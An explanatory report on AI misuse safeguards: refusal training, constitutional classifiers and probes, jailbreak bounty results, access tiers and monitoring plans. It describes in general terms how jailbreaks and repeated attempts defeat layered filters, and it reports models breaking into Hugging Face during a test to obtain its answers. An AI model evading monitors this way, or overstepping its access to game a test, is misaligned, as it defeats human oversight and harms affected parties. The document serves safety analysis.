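# Can AI models be kept from harmful use after release, when their safeguards keep being broken?

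## What the question means and how AI safeguards work

AI safeguards are the technical measures that developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as working code for breaking into a bank or advice on growing a dangerous virus. The large language models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude learned programming, chemistry and biology from enormous collections of text, and much of what they learned could help criminals as well as students. So developers train their models to decline dangerous requests and add filters around them. They also bring in testers to act as attackers, a practice called red-teaming.

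Testers usually get past AI models' safeguards. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the institute's staff had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Companies release the models anyway. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model up to then. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was also the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. At that level a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Yet the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released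 with the model, says that some attacks of the most serious kind are still likely to exist for any model built this way. Anthropic, which makes Claude, takes a similar view. When it put its model Claude Fable 5 back on sale after a suspension in June 2026, it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully proof against such attacks is "probably impossible".

A company that releases a model expecting its safeguards to fail occasionally is either reckless or counting on imperfect safeguards to be enough. To judge which, one has to know what danger the safeguards are meant to prevent, how they work, and how much they have to achieve.

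### Two senses of "rogue model"

A rogue model is a deployed model that serves harmful ends. This can happen because a person uses it to do harm, or because it acts harmfully when nobody asked it to.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a group that the company linked to Russian state espionage used Claude to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and makers of military drones. The aim came from the human operator, not Claude, though the operator stepped in mainly to adjust the automated routines.

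The standard example of a model acting unasked comes from July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, during an internal test of their hacking skill, had reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off its usual filters for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how the same models behave in a product that customers use. Still, in its planning for Astra, OpenAI treated malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate pathways to harm, each with its own protections.

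Most of the debate about safeguards concerns malicious users. When a developer closes one gap, these users look for another.

### Weights, knowledge and refusal training

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, passes them through the network to get a likely next piece of text, and repeats the process. The weights hold everything the model has learned and are stored in a set of files. Anyone with those files and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

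The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set a model's numerical weights. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each mistake. The model picks up its knowledge at this stage, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. One common method rewards the model for answers that human raters like and penalises it for those they dislike.

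Refusal training belongs to this later stage. The developer gives the model harmful requests, including attacks that worked in the past, and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model tends to respond to such requests, but it does not remove the underlying knowledge, such as chemistry, from the weights.

Two results show that a model keeps the knowledge and skills that its safeguards stop it from using. When testers at the UK AI Security Institute got past a model's safeguards, its answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The answers would have been poor if refusal training had erased the knowledge. OpenAI reported that Astra, in its ordinary configuration, completed 2.4% of a set of requests to write code demonstrating that a software flaw is exploitable. It completed 92% in the configuration that OpenAI offers to vetted security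 teams.

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering it out of the training data, or they can try to suppress that knowledge after training. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering shows promise for broad fields of knowledge, but methods for suppressing knowledge after training have so far proved fragile.

Refusal is a learned tendency, so it can fail on a request that looks unlike the ones in training. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only one narrow answer, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole area, such as biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of them. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a single answer may not be enough to do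 serious damage. OpenAI supposes, for example, that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help across many steps. This hypothesis is plausible, but it fits a long laboratory project better than an attack that needs only one piece of code.

### One request through the layers of a closed model

Astra is a closed model, which means it runs only on servers that its developer or the developer's partners control. Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks it to troubleshoot an experiment on a respiratory virus. OpenAI restricts such help because the same advice could serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons project.

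Access controls determine who may use a model, and which version, before the person types anything. OpenAI lets vetted life-science organisations apply for a more permissive configuration, and it can switch on a stricter one where it sees a higher risk. Anthropic went further with its summer 2026 models and released one underlying model under two names. It put Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, on general sale, and gave Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The person in the example has no special status and gets the standard version.

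The request then reaches the model, whose refusal training should make it decline. A jailbreak could still get the model to start answering.

A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. In higher-risk uses, one set of Astra's classifiers tracks the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. All conversations also pass through a two-step screen. A fast classifier picks out anything on a sensitive topic, and a slower, more thorough model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

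Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a set of written rules. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not making a banned chemical weapon. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by almost a quarter. To save money, a later design works in two steps. A check that needs very little computing power screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This design adds about 1% to computing costs.

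Classifiers also block harmless requests, sometimes by design. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through, though this inconveniences legitimate users. The question "What is protein?" once set off Fable 5's filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The problem is especially hard in computer security because, as Anthropic points out, a hired tester doing legitimate work and an attacker can take the same actions. The difference is who is acting and with whose permission, which a classifier often cannot determine.

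If the answer also gets past the classifiers, the company can still monitor use across conversations and accounts. Monitoring catches things that no check of a single message can, such as a user who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI sends accounts that are flagged often enough to automated review, and sometimes to human review, and may then restrict or ban them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar process, in which investigators look into suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Monitoring tends to limit harm that has already begun. Anthropic's team uncovered the Russian espionage operation, for example, after the group had already stolen a good deal.

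No developer relies on any one of these layers alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, describes training as the first line of defence and separate classifiers as standard for leading models, because training alone does not stop all misuse. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a stack lets little through if the holes are in different places.

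Layered safeguards block much more when their failures are independent. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten (an invented figure) and their misses are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. If the same trick fools every layer, one in ten gets through, no fewer than with a single layer. Attackers look for such tricks. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

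### The same model on a stranger's computer

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Suppose Astra's weights were also online and the person with the virus question had downloaded them.

Access controls no longer work because there is no account to restrict. The classifiers are separate programs, and the person doesn't run them. Nobody at OpenAI sees the conversation, so the company can't monitor it or ban the person. Only refusal training is built into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can undo it. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can teach a model to stop refusing, much as fine-tuning taught it to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute calls the basic techniques for this cheap. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard in this way.

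Releasing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to fix it later. When testers find a jailbreak in a closed model, the company can change the model or its filters on its own servers, and every user gets the fix. With open weights, it can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work. Websites that host models can take them down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual users but a minor one for determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. They add that many users lack the skill or the motive to strip a model's safeguards.

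If a developer keeps certain material out of the training data, the model still lacks that knowledge after someone downloads it, and that person would have to supply the material. For this reason, research on protecting open-weight models has come to focus more on what models learn than on what they refuse.

Openness is also a matter of degree. Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers but let customers fine-tune the model there. This helps businesses with special needs, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that it may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

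### Three standards for control

People who disagree about whether harmful use is a tractable problem often judge success by different standards. The strictest standard is that no misuse gets through, so a single working jailbreak counts as failure. OpenAI and Anthropic both concede that they cannot promise to meet it. It is the natural standard for harms that would be catastrophic even once, such as an engineered pandemic.

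A more modest aim is to make breaking the safeguards cost more than most attackers can spend. In July 2026, FAR.AI researchers ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker with their tools would have to pay to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI cautions that this does not certify either model as secure, and that a skilled attacker would probably do better than its figures suggest. A cost of $14,000 would deter casual attackers but hardly an intelligence service. Also, only the first attacker has to pay, because once someone posts a jailbreak online, others can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

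Under the third standard, safeguards only have to delay misuse until other defences are ready. The UK AI Security Institute explains that building a model of any given ability quickly gets cheaper, so somebody will eventually offer the same ability without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable and most widely used models can still postpone that moment. The adaptation buffer is the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available without safeguards. Governments and companies can use this time to repair software or prepare for outbreaks.

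The institute's testers attacked two models, released six months apart, to get answers that would help someone misuse biology. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in ten minutes with a method that was already public. Breaking the later model's took more than seven hours and a universal jailbreak that the testers had to invent. Both models failed by the standard that nothing should get through, but by the standard of effort, the later one was about forty times harder to break. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did, which would stop most amateurs but not a patient specialist.

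The later model can also pass the test of delay, even though seven hours is itself a negligible delay. The delay that matters is how long people without that expertise have to wait for an easier route. This depends on things outside the model: whether anyone publishes the jailbreak, how soon an equally able model appears with open weights, and what defenders have done by then.

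## The view that layered safeguards can work well enough

Developers of closed models, and some of the people who test them, accept that some attacks will succeed but think safeguards can keep harmful use to a tolerable level. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it wanted any remaining jailbreaks to be slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

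FAR.AI, which does not sell a model, is more optimistic in one respect. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each class. It concludes, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." On this view, Grok 4.5 was cheap to break because its developer had not yet put in place defences that its rivals already had.

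Supporters of this view argue that serious harm usually takes many steps, so safeguards don't have to stop every request. Most people who want to misuse a model have little skill, money or patience. The layers fail in different places, so one will usually catch an attack that another misses. If an attack gets past them all, the developer of a closed model can fix the weakness for every user at once. How far this argument holds depends on how the layers work, and classifiers provide most of the protection.

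### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic uses a constitution, its written rules on permitted and forbidden topics, to train a classifier that filters content. A version of Claude without refusal training writes many requests on each topic, along with answers to them. Software then translates and rewords these examples so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms, and another automated process adds newly invented attacks. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a small language model on the labelled examples to tell permitted content from forbidden content. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

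The 2025 design used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer as the model wrote it. After each word or piece of a word, the second classifier estimated the probability that the full answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold that the developer chose, the system cut the answer off. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent conversations.

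Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total over two months. They had to find a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained such a jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too often to be usable as a product.

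A retrained version refused far fewer conversations. Its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the same model without classifiers, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the research paper, almost 14,000 people tried, 339 got past the first question, and four got past all eight. Those four succeeded on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

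These numbers are good evidence that few people have the skill to break a well-protected model, although prize hunters may differ from criminals. They also show that there is usually someone who can. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live product it could have investigated the accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

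### The 2026 redesign

Further testing exposed a flaw in the design. One classifier checked only requests and the other only answers, so some attacks got past both because the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so much of the paper is about reducing that compute.

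They first put a small classifier in front of a larger one, so that the larger one checked only suspicious exchanges. Together with a more efficient version of the larger classifier, this cut the computation needed for screening by more than four fifths. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which removed most of the remaining computation. The probe is a very simple classifier that uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it can score every exchange with almost no extra work. If the score is high enough, the larger classifier also checks the text, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

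Training a probe to score unfinished answers for harm is difficult because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless sentences, but only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. The shared opening then counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. A simple training rule would teach the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful, and the probe would interrupt many harmless answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave most of the weight in training to the words that the probe already rated as most suspicious, so the opening had almost no effect on training. They also averaged the scores over 16 words or pieces of words at a time, which keeps one odd term from triggering a block.

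Paid attackers tested four safeguard designs. In the table, a serious break is any attack that drew harmful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
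| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In about 1,700 hours of attack, the last design had one serious break and no universal jailbreak. It clearly takes less compute to run than the 2025 design, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker because the counts are so small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious breaks on average, and there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The evidence of improved security is stronger for the three newer designs taken together, which had eight serious breaks in nearly a million attempts.

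A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that other people are able to find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker a worse model. Two of the attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%. But defenders can't count on this, because the jailbroken models that the UK AI Security Institute tested answered almost as accurately as unprotected ones.

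### Do the layers fail together?

In the earlier example of three layers, one harmful request in a thousand got through if the layers failed independently, and one in ten if the same technique defeated them all. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, but even a rare shared weakness can account for most of the failures. Suppose one attack in a hundred uses a technique that defeats every layer, while each layer still misses a tenth of all attacks and the failures are otherwise independent. About 11 attacks in a thousand then get through, and ten of those use the shared technique, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

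The same reasoning applies to the steps of a harmful project. In the 2025 bounty programme, the most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used this result to illustrate the odds for someone who needs help with a long series of steps. With a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten is about 0.6%. This is a strong argument for imperfect safeguards if success at one step tells you little about success at the next, but a universal jailbreak breaks that assumption.

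Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. Without safeguards, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This figure is low because many attackers had watered down their questions to get past the filters. Refusal training brought it down to 14%, the request classifier to 2%, and the answer classifier to 0.5%. If one technique had defeated every layer each time, the later layers would have added nothing. Refusal training looks weak here partly because the attackers were working on a model that already had it and had presumably kept the prompts that got past it. The test also reused old prompts, whereas a live attacker would have adapted to each new layer.

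The 2026 work by Cunningham and colleagues offers more direct evidence. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, they found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore caught more attacks than combining two classifiers. This makes sense because the probe reads the model's internal numbers, while the classifier reads the text. But both learned from examples based on the same written rules, so both are likely to miss any danger the rules leave out.

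Using a probe to screen exchanges for a larger classifier saves compute, but it gives up some of the protection that layers are supposed to provide. The larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attack that evades the probe gets past both. Anthropic compensates by making the probe easy to trigger. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused only 0.05% of all exchanges.

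How well layered safeguards work depends on the attacker. Against someone who pastes in tricks from a web forum, the layers are nearly independent, because a trick that gets past one will usually fail at the next. A skilled attacker searches for a single technique that defeats every layer and, with enough time, tends to find it.

Repeated attempts can partly make up for a lack of skill. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. A filter that stops 93% of attempts therefore gives little protection against someone who can keep trying unnoticed.

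Developers have some ways to make repeated attempts to break safeguards harder. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. It also charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

### What the safety margin costs

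When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the request normally goes to a weaker model. Requests about hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8, and requests about biology go to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice and gets an answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger the switch without typing anything suspicious.

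This arrangement limits what an attacker gains by simply asking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September successor, the classifiers triggered so consistently in tests of hacking skill that the new model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The arrangement also makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user still gets a capable model, so the company can set a wider safety margin.

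Fable 5's margin was very wide. At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On a service with ten million sessions a day (an invented figure), that could still mean almost half a million interruptions. The 2026 classifiers in the table refused only 0.05% of requests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a session can contain many requests, but most of the gap probably comes from the subject matter. The classifiers in the table covered only weapons of mass destruction, while Fable 5's also covered hacking and, at first, almost all of biology, fields in which dangerous requests look much more like ordinary work.

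For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It calls a request "dual use" if it could serve either an attacker or a defender.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing code that exploits a software flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
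| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging a program or installing security updates | Allow, though some blocks happen by mistake |

The most serious practical objection to this view concerns the middle two rows. Security professionals break into systems with the owners' permission, and wide margins stop them from using the best tools. *Claude Fable 5*, a post by the security testing company CovertSwarm, acknowledges that most office workers would barely notice interruptions in 5% of sessions, but says that for security testers, "that 5% is the job." Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly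 because of the interruptions. If security testers or other customers move to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic loses their business and the wide margin protects nobody from them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the margin in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic was never going to offer the general public the model without safeguards, so the practical alternative to getting the weaker model 5% of the time was getting it all the time. This is a good answer to the office worker, but it is less reassuring to a security team defending a network against people who may have found a jailbreak or may be using another company's model.

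A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting more attacks through. When Fable 5 launched, almost all biology requests were blocked. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, listed harmless uses in detail with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often in the company's tests. Most questions about symptoms and lab results now get through.

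Virology, toxicology and drug design still have no clear line between harmful and legitimate requests, and better rules may not solve that. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request may read the same whether the person wants a medicine or a poison.

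In hacking, Anthropic has found a partial way around this. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, but the classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which are what companies usually ship. Defenders normally have the source code of their own products, while attackers often don't. Anthropic can apply this rule without knowing anything about the user, but the rule is rough, because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, which runs much of the internet, and some defenders have to examine compiled programs. Developers can separate the remaining cases only if they know who is asking.

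### Repairs come after the break

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) makes the sceptic's point briefly in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Anthropic had presented Fable 5 as the version with guardrails against cyberattacks, and people got past them within days. People dispute how much that bypass mattered, but the general objection doesn't depend on it. A developer can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, so someone always has to break the model first.

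After Amazon researchers reported a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging. Quick repairs like this widen the safety margin, but a long series of them could make the model steadily more annoying to use unless slower improvements restore the lost usability.

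The slower kind of repair removes a whole class of weakness. The classifier that checks requests and answers together did this, and the rate of serious breaks fell by more than half. But Anthropic published that design about eleven months after the public challenge of February 2025, and a delay that long gives an attacker who already has a working technique plenty of time to use it.

Developers reply that they try to have friendly testers find weaknesses before attackers do. Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable 5 for more than 1,000 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. The company has since opened a permanent channel for reports. Outside testing and reporting help most with weaknesses that many people could find, because a report from one honest finder is enough to get them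 fixed. They help much less with a rare technique that a spy agency discovers and keeps secret, because the developer then has to notice the misuse in its own traffic.

FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the protection as a whole depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach. Fable 5's safeguards can keep attackers from abilities that only Fable 5 has, but not from help that Grok 4.5 can also give, and FAR.AI put the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards against hacking at $24. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard built entirely from defences that some developers already use, which governments could require of any company that wants public contracts. That would give companies with weaker safeguards a reason to improve them, at least if they keep their models on their own servers.

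## The view that access should be restricted and use monitored

Classifiers often can't distinguish a hired security tester from a criminal, so some researchers and companies conclude that controls should depend mainly on who is using the model.

The argument has four premises. First, however well a developer trains and filters a model, someone will find a way past the safeguards. Second, few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous abilities, such as altering viruses or breaking into networks. Third, the developer can identify those people. Fourth, it can monitor everyone else closely enough that it can ban people who try to get around the restrictions before they do much harm. If all four are true, a developer can keep harmful use low even if someone can always jailbreak its models.

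OpenAI and Anthropic already concede that someone will always find a jailbreak. The number of people who need dangerous abilities varies by field. Hardly anyone needs help growing a virus, but anyone who runs a website may need to find its security flaws. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by the research organisation GovAI, recommends more targeted measures where possible, because limits on what a model can do also hinder harmless uses. It accepts even fairly blunt limits where the possible harm is severe.

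### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane (2022) makes an early version of the argument in *Structured Access*. A trained model is both a file and a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without letting them copy the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

Shevlane thinks publishing only part of a model works less well than keeping the model's file and controlling how people use it. The same knowledge can be put to good or bad use, so a user either knows too little to use the technology at all or knows enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online had the whole chatbot, and nobody else could use it. A developer that keeps the file can also limit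 how many questions people ask and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane adds that rules about who may use a model achieve little unless the developer also stops users from altering or copying it.

This explains why a developer should keep the weights, but people can also jailbreak a model on the developer's own servers. In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris proposed a plan in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that was meant to work even if future models were as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of the time. The plan relies on catching attackers, because someone trying to make a biological weapon probably needs hundreds of answers and the developer has to catch that person only once.

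They would leave biology, especially virology, out of the main model's training data, then train a second version with that data for users who need it. Those users would show identification, such as a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several AI monitors would check the exchanges, some reading only the question or only the answer, so that an attacker could not easily fool them all with one trick. Human experts would read the exchanges that the monitors rated most suspicious. The company would permanently cut off anyone caught seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI. People who only tried to jailbreak the model would lose access too.

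Suppose a weapon project takes 100 questions, and the experts have time to read one query in a thousand. If each dangerous question has a 5% chance of reaching them, the chance that none does is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the experts would catch the attacker about 99.4% of the time. Repeated attempts help an attacker who faces only a filter, because one success is enough, but if the company also bans people, each attempt gives it another chance to catch them.

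The result depends heavily on the number of questions. With the same 5% chance, the experts would catch about 79% of people who needed 30 answers and only 40% of those who needed ten. Redwood Research acknowledges that a few excellent answers might be enough, though it doubts this. The calculation also assumes that the monitors' misses are independent, so it doesn't hold if an attacker finds wording that gets past all of them every time. The proposal therefore includes a test in which hired experts try to ask roughly 50 varied questions on bioterrorism without being caught.

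The system would also be more likely to fail if many people attacked it. With 200 attackers, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got through. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that if the FBI had more than three open investigations into weapon projects that used the model, the company would have to close the biology version or make its monitoring much more reliable.

The calculation is different for hacking because thousands of people already do it for a living. A model does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, so each harmful answer matters less. Redwood Research suggests that a company might keep the damage below $100 million even if criminals got up to 100,000 such answers, so monitoring can miss more of them. But the developer probably can't keep hacking out of its main model the way it might keep out virology, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs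 can also find the ones that attackers use.

### From Project Glasswing to tiers of access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company had yet to develop safeguards to block its most dangerous answers. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

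In June the company added about 150 organisations, including providers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access, a sensible precaution because someone who broke into a partner's network might be able to use the model.

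A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. A good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore give an outsider the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for its partners. A separate biology model would not have this weakness, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model never learned. So unless monitoring catches the outsider first, restricting access to the hacking abilities works only as well as the safeguards on the public version, which people who favour access controls had hoped not to depend on.

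OpenAI's policy was at first more open than the one for Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations were getting in April. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was adding tiers for verified users that month. The company became more cautious with Astra. Shortly before the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

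Both companies now use access tiers. The table combines the October 2026 terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with the late November terms of OpenAI's programme, now named Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default cap on users |
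| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Breaking into systems with permission, writing code that exploits flaws | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | The most dangerous techniques | Up to 25 users; the US government helps review applications |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Much the same defensive work | By itself, no fewer refusals on the newest models |
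| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and other large organisations | Advanced security testing and research | The GPT-6 Cyber model needs separate approval |

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly reversed positions on individual access since April. An independent researcher can now apply to use Anthropic's Mythos models with reduced safeguards, but has no regular way to get the same from GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI requires Daybreak Red, which doesn't accept applications from individuals. In June, OpenAI's default model, GPT-5.5, still refused approved defenders less often, but the company's entry tier hasn't kept pace with its more capable models.

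To join Anthropic's programme, an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its business registration number and confirm that it has certain security measures. A company's own testing team that wants Red Team Access must also offer evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

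A company can't tell from an identity check what an approved person will do later, so it attaches conditions to approval. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Most members must let it keep records of their use so it can look for misuse later, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time. An organisation that exceeds its cap on users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI keeps some safeguards on even for Daybreak Red and bars customers from passing their access to others.

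A ban achieves little if the banned person can open an account with a rival company, so companies also need to warn one another. After its dispute with the US government in June, Anthropic promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give them its threat reports before publication. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that they all understand a warning in the same way. These plans cover techniques and patterns of misuse, but not a shared list of banned customers. Such a list would do more to stop someone from moving between companies, but a customer banned by mistake at one company would be shut out of all of them.

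### Keeping a model from the public, or not building it

None of this works for open-weight models. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede the point. In the comments on their post *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, on the forum LessWrong, the reply to a reader was that the hope would be to prevent the release of dangerous open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) take a less sweeping position in *Beyond the Binary* and would let developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

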